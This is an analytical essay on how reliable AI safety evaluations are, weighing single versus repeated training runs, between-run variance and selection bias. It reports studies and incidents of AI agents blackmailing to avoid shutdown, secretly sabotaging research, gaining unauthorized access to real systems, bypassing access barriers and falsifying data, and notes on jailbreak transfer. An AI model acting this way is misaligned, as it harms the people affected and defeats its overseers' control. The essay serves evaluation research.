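AI agents sometimes take harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this. In their central experiments, they trained Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model could not have read about these scenarios, because Anthropic finished pretraining it before publishing its work on them.

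The first experiment used training data that closely resembled the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. A judge model then filtered out the responses in which the AI took the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then tried to improve the reasoning in the responses by adding an instruction while the model wrote them, for example to think carefully, act openly and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training. The new responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, while the old ones often ignored the chance to misbehave. The rate fell to about 3% with the best instruction, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data.

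Three million tokens of "difficult advice" conversations, in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice, worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The most important step in making this dataset was having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%. Without an earlier step that improved the prompts, it was 2%, which Kutasov and colleagues describe as within error bars.

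The researchers don't state what those error bars cover or how many training runs they did per dataset. They write as if each dataset had produced one model, so the most natural reading is that they did one run per dataset.

The advice conversations differ from the tests in that the AI has no decision of its own to make. They are closer to the tests in another way, because the process for writing them started from a summary of the researchers' concern that a model would take extreme action to advance its own interests. Kutasov and colleagues also tried many versions of their datasets and used the tests to choose among them. However, the model trained on difficult advice also scored best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

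### What one run per dataset can show

In an experiment that compares several versions of training, each version is called an arm. With one run per arm, the difference between two arms includes the luck of both runs. Suppose that the between-run standard deviation is 5 percentage points in each arm. For independent runs the variances add up, so the standard deviation of the difference is

√(5² + 5²) = 7.1 points

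The table applies this to the results of Kutasov and colleagues. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, assuming roughly normal errors.

| Comparison | Difference | In standard deviations | Probability from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (22%) and filtered responses (15%) | 7 points | 1.0 | 32% |
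| Filtered responses (15%) and better reasoning (3%) | 12 points | 1.7 | 9% |
| Before training (22%) and better reasoning (3%) | 19 points | 2.7 | 0.7% |

Under this assumption, the fall from 22% to 15% might occur between two runs of the same procedure, but the fall to 3% would be hard to explain by luck. The middle row matters most for the researchers' conclusion that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions, and these two runs provide only moderate evidence for that row.

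The first and last rows may overstate the uncertainty. If the 22% is for the released Claude Sonnet 4, and the question is only whether further training improves that model, the starting point is fixed and only the new run varies. The standard deviation is then 5 points, and the falls in those rows are 1.4 and 3.8 standard deviations. The middle row stays the same because it compares two new runs.

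The between-run standard deviation of 5 points is an assumption, and a different value could change the conclusion. If both arms vary, the fall from 22% to 3% is more than two standard deviations of the difference as long as the between-run standard deviation is below 6.7 points. For the fall from 22% to 15%, it would have to be below 2.5 points.

The 3% is also the best result from eight different instructions. If all eight had the same marginal error and the runs differed only by luck, the best result would on average be about 7 points below that error. Part of the fall to 3% could therefore come from selecting the best result. The larger dataset required a new run with the same method, and that run reached 1%, which gives some protection against this selection effect.

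### How much such runs differ in practice

A study by another group gives a rough idea of whether 5 points is realistic. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can follow a charter of rules about fairness between crews or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest.

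When the two later pointed to different crews, this model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the AI chose the cheaper crew against the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

Each of these figures comes from 3,000 decisions by one trained model. Baines and colleagues state that they used one seed per cell in most places because more midtraining would have taken too much time and computing power. But if runs vary by 5 points, a drop of 77 points is about 11 standard deviations, so chance can't plausibly explain it. The conflicting examples also lowered the rate in all 13 pairs of models, which differed in size (12 to 110 billion weights), amount of midtraining or method. The drops ranged from 11 to 77 points.

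The study's control models can be used to estimate the variation between runs. Baines and colleagues midtrained these models on unrelated text, using four different amounts for each model size, and then gave them the same fine-tuning. The four controls with 12 billion weights followed the charter in 21%, 29%, 18% and 22% of decisions, and the four with 27 billion weights in 40%, 32%, 26% and 43%. Neither series rises or falls steadily with the amount of text, so chance probably explains much of the spread. The standard deviations are 4.7 and 7.7 points. The limited number of test decisions accounts for less than 1 point of each.

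The estimates are rough because they come from only four models per size, and choices in a trading game may vary more or less than blackmail does. Still, these figures and the standard error of 3.44 points that Chang and colleagues found for a single model suggest that 5 points is reasonable for failure rates that are not close to zero.

Variation of this size matters for the study's smaller effects. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared in midtraining but never in fine-tuning. With charter midtraining, GLM-4.5-Air followed these two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without it. For the model with 27 billion weights, the rates were 37% and 26%. If runs of the second model have a standard deviation of 7.7 points on this measure too, its 11-point gain is only about one standard deviation of the difference between two runs. Baines and colleagues call the generalization to these rules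 inconsistent, but single runs can't show whether the two models really generalize differently.

The test was close to the training in that it used the same game, with new prompts. A test in ordinary conversation would have missed the main result. When asked questions, the model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time knew its rules equally well and were about equally likely to favour rules over profit.

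### When many arms move the same way

A defender of single runs can reply that the arms of an experiment support each other. Kutasov and colleagues report a starting rate of 22%, and rates of 15%, 3%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 19% for six versions of the training. All six are below 22%, and it seems unlikely that every one is lower by chance.

The number of arms alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because all six are compared with the same starting model. If training made no difference and all seven figures came from equally variable runs, the starting model would have a one in seven chance of being the worst. If the starting model's figure is instead fixed, and each new run is equally likely to land above or below it, the chance that all six land below it is one in 64.

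The size of the effects strengthens the reply. Four of the six versions ended between 1% and 3%, although they used different instructions, datasets or amounts of data. They would probably not have ended so close together if luck moved each result by about 5 points. This suggests that the between-run standard deviation is well below 5 points at such low rates, as expected when rates have little room to fall. The results give little evidence about the variation around 15% or 20%, and four runs could easily fail to reveal that a procedure occasionally produces a bad model.

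Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, in amounts of up to about 350 million tokens, and found that the blackmail rate kept falling as the amount grew. With one run at each of many amounts, the trend estimates the effect of more data, and the scatter around the trend includes random variation between runs. The researchers note one complication: the smaller datasets were not random samples of the larger ones. In a separate comparison, a large set of such documents together with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

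Averaging over many arms doesn't remove the effect of whatever they have in common. Most of the test-like and advice datasets were used to fine-tune the same starting model, Claude Sonnet 4, so together they are evidence about fine-tuning that model. Some experiments used smaller Haiku models, so the broader conclusion also has evidence from a second starting point.

### Many benchmarks and few runs

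A result measured on many benchmarks can look as if it came from many training runs. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained an OpenAI model with reinforcement learning on a mixture in which 5% of the data rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared it with a model that received the same amount of training without this data. The model trained with the data did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant.

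The error bars cover the test samples, and the number of times each model was trained is not stated. The significance tests therefore compare the conditional errors of two finished models, and show that one is better than the other on many evaluations.

The 53 evaluations are not independent. If they were, and a model with no real advantage had an even chance of winning each one, it would win 44 or more about once in 1.6 million attempts. The study's hypothesis is that a few broad traits affect a model's behaviour across many evaluations, and the researchers found some support for this. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores on different alignment evaluations were weakly correlated, and one common factor explained 28% of their variance. If a training run happens to strengthen one of these traits, it can raise scores on many evaluations at once, and Jordan's formula then gives a large between-run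 variance. So the more these traits affect scores, the less the 44 wins help predict the result of another run.

Training more models under different conditions helps here more than adding benchmarks. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model whose trait data came only from conversations about health. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including tests of cheating on coding tasks. Another model, whose trait data excluded health and science conversations, improved on health evaluations. A model trained on the same conversations as the main one but rewarded for general helpfulness did not improve significantly.

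The three models rewarded for beneficial traits improved, while the two without those rewards scored about the same as each other. If each model is a single run and they differed only by luck, the three would rank above the other two one time in ten. The sizes of the gains are further evidence against luck. For example, on coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, the model trained on health conversations scored 26 points higher than the comparison model. A second run of the comparison model would still have been useful, because every gain is measured against it.

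The evaluations look very different from the training data in format, subject and grading, but Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that some may depend on the same underlying traits, such as honesty. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The average gain was 3.6 points on these, and therefore about 11.5 points on the other 37. Part of this gap may come from differences in what the evaluations measure, but a developer estimating the improvement in deployment should probably give the smaller figure more weight.

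She should also check whether refusals count as failures. The trained model refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations and 2.7% of everyday requests, while the comparison model refused 13.2% and 1.5%. Refusals do not explain most of the gains, since the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused. But if refusals count as failures, a user with harmless questions would see slightly more failures.

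### A negative result from three runs

Single runs also limit what a negative result can show. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three models about the size of o4-mini. One was midtrained on 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AIs that behave well, one was midtrained on similar documents about AIs that behave badly, and one skipped this stage. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

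On multiple-choice questions similar to the midtraining documents, the model trained on good examples ranked first and the one trained on bad examples ranked last, as expected. In conversations less similar to the documents, the model trained on good examples and the middle-ranked model behaved about equally well on most tests, and no worse than the model trained on bad examples. On agentic tasks, the three models' averages did not differ significantly.

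This shows that the documents made little measurable difference between these particular models on the more distant tests. It is weaker evidence that the method has no effect. If good examples improved behaviour by 7 points and training runs varied by 5 points, the model trained on those examples would still do no better than the comparison model about one time in six. Running more tests on the same three models would not reduce this risk.

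On one benchmark, the model midtrained on bad examples behaved better than the one midtrained on good examples. OpenAI says it has no good explanation for this, but suggests that bad examples may help a model learn from later training. Ordinary variation between training runs could also have produced this result.

The experiment doesn't contradict the positive results of Kutasov and colleagues, who trained their models on the documents and then on well-behaved responses, or on harmless ones in reinforcement learning. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the midtraining, and describes its findings as early.

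### Studies that repeat the training

When a study averages over several runs, its error bars can support a claim about the procedure. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) midtrained models on documents discussing a Model Spec, a written description of how a model should behave and why. They then fine-tuned the models on short conversations that followed the spec and tested them as company email agents that discover they may be replaced.

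The average misbehaviour rate fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B, both open models. With a competing method, which fine-tunes on conversations that include the model's reasoning, the rates were 48% and 14% respectively. Each figure is an average over four training seeds, and the error bars extend one standard error on either side.

With four runs, a 95% interval for a normally distributed quantity would extend about 3.2 standard errors each way, making it roughly three times as long as the one-standard-error bars. But the averages are much more informative than single runs. If single runs had a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between 14% and 7% for Qwen3-32B would be about two standard deviations of the difference between two four-run averages, compared with one for two single runs.

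In their summary of the work, the researchers do not say whether using a new seed meant repeating the midtraining or only the fine-tuning. This choice affects which average the result estimates, and it made a large difference in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments.

In one of the study's figures, the error bands show variation between tests rather than between training runs. For this figure, Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 but trained only once at each amount. The claim that midtraining can replace up to 60 times as much fine-tuning data therefore rests on single runs, although the model with midtraining did better at every amount they tried.

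The tests differed greatly from the training in format but less in subject. The models had learned from short conversations and then had to act over many steps with tools. But the spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort an AI's judgement, and the tests put the models in situations that could provoke that fear. The result supports the method for failures that a spec's writers can foresee, and is weaker evidence about failures they can't.

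*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* also varied the training data. For each of three seeds, it drew a new split of the 144 agent tasks into a training half and a test half. It trained four open models separately on data from each of two evaluators, and scored each trained model with the other evaluator. Every average over the four models covers 4 models × 2 evaluators × 3 seeds = 24 training runs.

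The study asks how much of the improvement from safety training survives later training for helpfulness. It calculates

persistence = (S_SH − S_H) / (S_S − S_H)

where S_S is the safety score after safety training alone, S_H the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_SH the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. A value of 1 means that helpfulness training did no damage, and 0 means that it undid everything. The average was 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 0.90 in one setting and from 0.76 to 0.94 in another. For individual models, it ranged from 0.64 to 1.05.

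The researcher calculated these intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks, evaluators and seeds, so they include variation between runs. They are probably somewhat too narrow, because resampling only three seeds understates the variance from this source by a third on average, which makes the standard deviation about 18% too small. The four starting models were held fixed, so the intervals don't include variation between models. The conclusion is about this kind of training on these models, and the test tasks came from the same benchmark as the training tasks. The study also doesn't rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to do much damage.

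### Claims about released models

Kutasov and colleagues also report on models that Anthropic released. Only two of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very different from those scenarios it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model.

Both findings concern Sonnet 4.5's conditional error, each on a different input distribution. Neither needs a second training run, because users interact only with this model. A test limited to blackmail would have misled them about its behaviour elsewhere, and repeating the training with new seeds would not have corrected that.

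The researchers also use the comparison as evidence that training on scenarios similar to the tests generalizes poorly. It is weaker evidence for this claim, because Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are different models and Anthropic had also changed its safety data, reinforcement learning tasks and rewards between them. The experiments that changed one dataset at a time are better suited to this question, even with one run each. Kutasov and colleagues note that the 0% rate for Opus 4.5 holds for their current tests and does not guarantee safety in every situation.

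System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, make similar claims, such as Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Opus 5. Error bars for released models usually cover only the uncertainty from the test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested 12 released models 20 times each in a fictional scenario where an AI agent objects to an experiment at an AI company. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 trials. Kimi K2.6 secretly took a small unauthorized step in one trial, and the other ten models did neither.

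The study's 95% intervals show how much a rate might change in another 20 trials of the same model. By the same formula, the rate of secret sabotage for Gemini 3.1 Pro could be from 34% to 74%, and a model with no cases in 20 trials could still have a rate of up to 16%. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models. They developed the scenario by searching for failures, mainly in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a different version might have exposed failures in other models.

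Broader claims about risk also tend to name particular models. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and extended this claim to future models within a specified scope. In a later review, METR (2026) examined a claim about the risk from automated research by "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model". This wording extends the claim to other models based on their capability, regardless of the procedure or run that produced them.

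In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An argument from limited capabilities does not depend on safety training generalizing. It would also apply to a model from another run of the same training procedure, if that model was no more capable, but it weakens as models become more capable.

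### Failures outside the tested conditions

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real.

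Anthropic had not found misalignment this severe in its tests before release. Those tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The incidents involved four different models, so a single unlucky training run is not a good explanation. If Anthropic had trained each model several times and averaged the results of its existing tests, it would have estimated the marginal error more accurately for the conditions it tested, but it would still have learned nothing about the conditions that caused the problem.

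The failure rate depends heavily on which conditions one counts. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work, and found no cases of similar severity beyond the four incidents, which comprised seven test runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts. But when Anthropic recreated one of the situations in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

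Anthropic is cautious about these last figures too. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. The company says that building tests that represent how a model will behave in deployment is an open research problem.

A single transcript can also be weak evidence of how a model behaves. In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack once it recognized that the systems were real. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance.

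Anthropic suspects that newer training tasks made its recent models less prone to this kind of biased reasoning. This is a claim about the training procedure. As evidence, the company reports that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test that was not part of the training. It does not state how many training runs this result is based on.

### The results side by side

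The table lists the training runs behind each reported number and the claim that the evidence supports most directly.

| Source | What the researchers trained or tested | Training runs per number | What the error bars cover | Distance of the test from training | Claim that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues, on methods | Claude Sonnet 4, fine-tuned on different datasets | Not stated | Not stated | Small for test-like scenarios, larger for difficult advice | Training on well-reasoned responses reduces misbehaviour in this starting model |
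| Kutasov and colleagues, on released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One released model | Not stated | Small for blackmail, large for the broader assessment | This model rarely blackmails in the tests but behaves worse elsewhere |
| Baines and colleagues | Open models with 4 to 110 billion weights, midtrained and fine-tuned | One in most places | Not stated for the main result | Same game, with new conflicts between rules and cost | A few conflicting examples can override midtraining in this game |
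| Jagadeesh and colleagues | An OpenAI model, with 5% of its reinforcement learning data on beneficial traits | Not stated | Test samples | Large in format and subject, possibly smaller in the traits tested | The trained model does better than the comparison model on most evaluations |
| OpenAI | Models the size of o4-mini, with good, bad or no midtraining examples | One | Not stated | From small to large | These three models differ little on the more distant tests |
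| Li and colleagues | Two open models with 32 billion weights | Four, but one when varying the amount of data | Training seeds, or tests when varying the amount of data | Large in format, small in subject | The method reduces average misbehaviour for these starting models |
| *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* | Four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights | Three seeds for each model and evaluator | Tasks, evaluators and seeds | Small: new tasks from the same benchmark | Most of the safety gain survives this kind of helpfulness training on average |
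| Lynch and colleagues | 12 released models, with no new training | One released model each | Another 20 trials of the same model | Not stated | Some of these models repeatedly misbehave in this scenario |
| Anthropic | Four Claude models involved in incidents | One model each | Not stated | Large: real systems where the models had been told to expect a simulation | Tests before release missed serious failures under conditions they did not include |

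## Carrying a result over to the next model

People often keep relying on a safety result after the tested model has changed. The conditional error, Err_T(Q), is the error of the weights that training run T produced. If those weights change, the new model has its own conditional error, and the old test is only indirect evidence about it. The strength of that evidence depends on what changed and on how much models made in that way differ from each other.

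### How weights change after a test

Outside evaluators often have to start before training has finished. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company ran its own tests on the released model unless it states otherwise, but gave outside evaluators "an early version of the checkpoint". These evaluators tested which requests the model would refuse and looked for deception and scheming. xAI doesn't report what they found or how the model changed afterwards, so readers can't tell whether the findings apply to the released model. xAI (2025) ran every evaluation of an earlier model, Grok 4 Fast, on a "near-final" checkpoint.

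OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar case. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a version that OpenAI calls near-final and representative. This version falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. The 95% Wilson interval is 0.11% to 0.27%, but it applies only to the checkpoint that Apollo tested. Extending it to the released model requires assuming that the last part of training did not change this behaviour. By contrast, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

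An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that most evaluation scores vary by at most a few percentage points, depending on the exact checkpoint, the software around the model and the evaluation run. Some behaviours change much more. According to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that nearly all severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions. Testing those versions would have made the final model look worse than it was. Late training could also make a model less safe.

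A successor model usually comes from a new run of a changed training procedure, and it can be worse than the model it replaces. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without the user's permission.

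Only some known weaknesses carry over to the next model. Chang and colleagues studied jailbreak prompts that got past one model's refusals at least nine times in ten. Of these prompts, 75% worked equally reliably on a second model if the two shared a base model, and 61% did if the models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data. Old jailbreaks are therefore worth trying on a successor, but the successor will also have weaknesses that nobody has looked for yet. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI both retried jailbreaks from earlier testing and searched for new ones.

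Customers change weights too, when they fine-tune a released model on their own data. Even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, by an amount that varies with the random seed. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a model's responses before an update can guarantee its alignment afterwards. If a thousand customers fine-tune the same model, they create a thousand models, each with its own conditional error. The developer can estimate the average of these errors by fine-tuning the model herself on several datasets like those her customers use, but an individual customer's model may still be much worse than average.

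Finally, a developer may update a model while people are using it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the August updates to ChatGPT, gives scores for several successive models on the same difficult prompts. The table shows the share of unsafe responses, which is much higher on these prompts than in ordinary use.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
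|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 15.6% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Gore | 39.6% | 20.3% | 17.3% | 23.5% |
| Sexual content | 16.4% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Hate | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

Some of these changes are probably noise. The figures for hate would fit a test with only 57 prompts, in which the last two models gave two unsafe responses and one unsafe response, respectively. OpenAI found statistically significant differences between the June update and the August model only for gore and sexual content.

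A model's name may not identify its weights. When OpenAI released the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, the July version remained in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI distinguishes the two by month, and anyone who cites a safety result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" should also give the month.

### Predicting the next run

Suppose a developer has trained five models with the same procedure and wants to predict the error of a sixth. She needs the marginal error, which is the best single guess, and the between-run variance, which determines how far off that guess may be.

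In an invented example, the five models have conditional errors of 0.8%, 1.0%, 1.2%, 1.4% and 1.6%, each measured on so many prompts that sampling error is negligible. Their mean is 1.2%, and their standard deviation s is 0.32 percentage points. For R runs with mean m, the 95% prediction interval for one more run is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/R)

The 1 under the square root accounts for random variation in the new run, and 1/R accounts for uncertainty about the true mean. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and is needed because she estimated the standard deviation from only a few runs. For five runs, t is 2.78, so the interval is 1.2 ± 2.78 × 0.32 × 1.10, or about 0.2% to 2.2%.

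The 95% confidence interval for the marginal error is narrower, from 0.8% to 1.6%. With more runs it would keep shrinking towards a single point, but the prediction interval would not. Even if she knew the mean and standard deviation exactly, the next run would still have a 5% chance of falling outside the range from 0.6% to 1.8%.

If the five errors had instead been 1.1%, 1.15%, 1.2%, 1.25% and 1.3%, the mean would be the same, but the prediction interval would run only from about 1.0% to 1.4%. A developer who must keep the error below 2% could then be fairly confident that the next run would meet that limit. In the original example, the next run has about a 4% chance of exceeding it.

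The calculation assumes that the conditional errors are independent and normally distributed across runs, and that the procedure, the deployment distribution and the scoring stay the same. The interval no longer applies if she adds new safety data before the sixth run, even if she has good reason to expect an improvement, or if the sixth run starts from a different base model than the one used for all five earlier runs.

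### Rare bad runs

Five runs are too few to show whether the errors are normally distributed. If the procedure occasionally produces a very bad model, five runs probably won't include one, and the prediction interval will then be far too optimistic. So the developer should also ask how often the procedure could produce a bad run, and define "bad" before she sees the results.

If a share p of runs is bad, the probability that R independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^R. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

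p = 1 − 0.05^(1/R)

For five clean runs, the bound is 45%, because a procedure that produces a bad model 45% of the time would still produce five good ones in a row about one time in 20.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the chance of a bad run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These bounds don't depend on the normal distribution, but they assume that the test detects every bad model. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles, so five clean runs would only rule out a share above 90%. A model that misbehaves only in situations absent from the test will pass no matter how many times the developer repeats the training.

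### Choosing the best of several models

Developers who train several models usually release the one with the best results. Suppose ten models all have a true error rate of exactly 2%, and each answers 1,000 prompts. By chance, their measured error rates will vary with a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or 0.44 percentage points. The lowest of ten normally distributed values is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the best model's expected measured error rate is about 1.3%, even though its true error rate is still 2%. With 100 such models, the lowest measured rate would be expected to be about 1%.

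Testing the chosen model on new prompts removes this bias, because its luck on the old prompts doesn't carry over. The developer must use the new result alone, since averaging it with the old one would keep half of the bias.

If the models really differ, choosing the best one also brings a real improvement. Suppose the ten models come from one procedure with a marginal error of 2% and a between-run standard deviation of 0.5 points. The observed scores vary with both the model and the sample of prompts, so their standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.44²), or 0.67 points. The best score is on average 1.03 points below the mean, at about 1.0%. Only 56% of the variance in the scores comes from real differences between models, so the chosen model's true error is on average 2 − 0.56 × 1.03, or about 1.4%. This improvement depends on the between-run variance being real. In Jordan's experiments with fully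 trained image classifiers, that variance was close to zero, and seeds that scored well on one test set had no advantage on another.

The same numbers mean something different if the ten models come from ten different *procedures*. Suppose all ten procedures have the same marginal error of 2%, and the developer trains one model with each to find out which works best.

| What she measures | Expected result |
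|---|---|
| The winning model on the original prompts | 1.0% |
| The same model on new prompts | 1.4% |
| A new run of the winning procedure, on new prompts | 2.0% |

If she wants a model to release, the middle row applies, and she has gained 0.6 points. But she hasn't gained a better procedure for future models, because the winner was only a good run. She can't find this out by testing on new prompts, so she has to train again. She could also train ten models every time and release the best. That would be a new procedure with a marginal error of about 1.4%, and it would take ten times as much training.

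Reusing one held-out evaluation (a set of prompts kept out of the training data) can bias the estimates of both conditional and marginal error. If the developer uses it only to choose among finished runs of a fixed procedure, the chosen model's score will, on average, underestimate its conditional error. The average score over all the runs, including the rejected ones, is still an unbiased estimate of the marginal error.

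The problem is worse if she uses the evaluation to adjust the procedure, for example by keeping each change to the training data that improves the score. Some of these changes will help only with the prompts in the evaluation. Every later run of the adjusted procedure then tends to do well on those prompts, so the estimate of the marginal error is too low as well. Averaging over more runs doesn't help, because they were all trained with the same changes. She needs new prompts, and also new runs if she chose the procedure based on single runs.

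Developers also select prompts, which can make a successor look better than it is. OpenAI built some of its safety tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. An old model will have failed some of these because of quirks of its run, and a new run of the same procedure would do better on them without being safer overall. Chang and colleagues found a drop of about 7% when they tried one model's most effective jailbreaks on another pretraining run, which gives an idea of the size of this effect. They chose the jailbreaks using half of the first model's responses and scored that model on the other half, so lucky responses did not inflate the difference.

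Tests built after training avoid some of these problems. OpenAI wrote two of its evaluations for GPT-6 Astra after the model's training had ended, so it could not have adjusted the training to them. One of them tests whether an agent respects a barrier, such as a message denying it access. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of trials, and Astra did so in 19%. The difference is good evidence about these two models in this kind of situation, though it could partly reflect random variation between training runs.

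### When another full run costs too much

Repeating the training of a frontier model is often unrealistic. Chang and colleagues cite 15,000 GPU-hours for pretraining one model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, 59 runs would take 885,000 GPU-hours, and the largest models need far more per run. A developer with that much computing power would probably rather train a better model than retrain the current one 58 times.

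This objection doesn't affect claims about a finished model, which she can test as often as she likes. For claims about the next run, it means she has to rely on substitutes, each of which leaves something out.

Repeating only the safety fine-tuning takes much less compute, but it doesn't measure how much results vary between base models. Suppose a developer fine-tunes one base model so many times that she knows the mean and variance of the results exactly. If pretraining runs and fine-tuning orders contribute to the variance in the ratio of 32 to 19 that Chang and colleagues found, and the errors are normally distributed, her 95% prediction interval would contain the result for a new base model only about 65% of the time. The interval is too narrow, and it is centred on the mean for the old base model.

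If the next model will start from the same base, as a routine update might, she has repeated the right part of the training. But she may still need to vary other things besides the order of the examples, such as the safety data or the responses the model writes during reinforcement learning.

A developer can repeat the whole procedure, including pretraining, with small models, as Chang and colleagues did with models of up to 1 billion weights. But the variance she finds between runs may not hold for a large model. In Jordan's BERT experiments, the standard deviation between runs was ten times as high for the larger model, whereas the two models that showed emergent misalignment consistently across seeds were among the largest tested. Small models are also incapable of some of the most serious failures. If a model can't break into a computer system, the developer can't learn from repeated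 runs of it how often larger models would try.

The developer could combine these two substitutes. In the small models of Chang and colleagues, the total between-run variance was about 2.7 times (51/19) the variance from fine-tuning order alone. If the same ratio held for her large model, she could multiply the standard deviation from her repeated fine-tuning by about 1.6 (√2.7). A late-stage standard deviation of 0.3 points would become about 0.5. Nobody has shown that the ratio is stable across model sizes, so this is a rough correction at best, but it is probably better than assuming that base models don't differ.

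A company that has released several models could treat their failure rates as if they came from repeated runs of one procedure. This requires almost no extra resources and includes the largest models. For sexual content, the four models in the table of ChatGPT updates had unsafe rates of 16.4%, 1.1%, 3.0% and 8.6%. The prediction formula gives an interval of zero to about 32% for the next release, which is too wide to be of much use.

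The interval also rests on false assumptions. Developers change the procedure between releases, usually to fix problems they found in the last model, so the differences between models reflect deliberate changes as well as chance. On self-harm, the unsafe rate fell from 15.6% to 6.6% over the four models. If that improvement was real, their average of about 10% would be a poor prediction for the fifth. Deliberate changes can make releases vary more than repeated runs of the same procedure would. But successive updates may share a base model, which makes them more alike than independent runs would be.

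Released models are also a filtered sample. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra keeps one disappointing result out of any average over released models. Such an average is appropriate for predicting the next *release*, as long as the company keeps filtering in the same way. But it overstates how good the models are that the training tends to produce, and it leaves out the results most needed to judge this. A company could correct the bias by recording the results of every large run, including those it abandons, but the records would still mix changes in the procedure with differences between runs.

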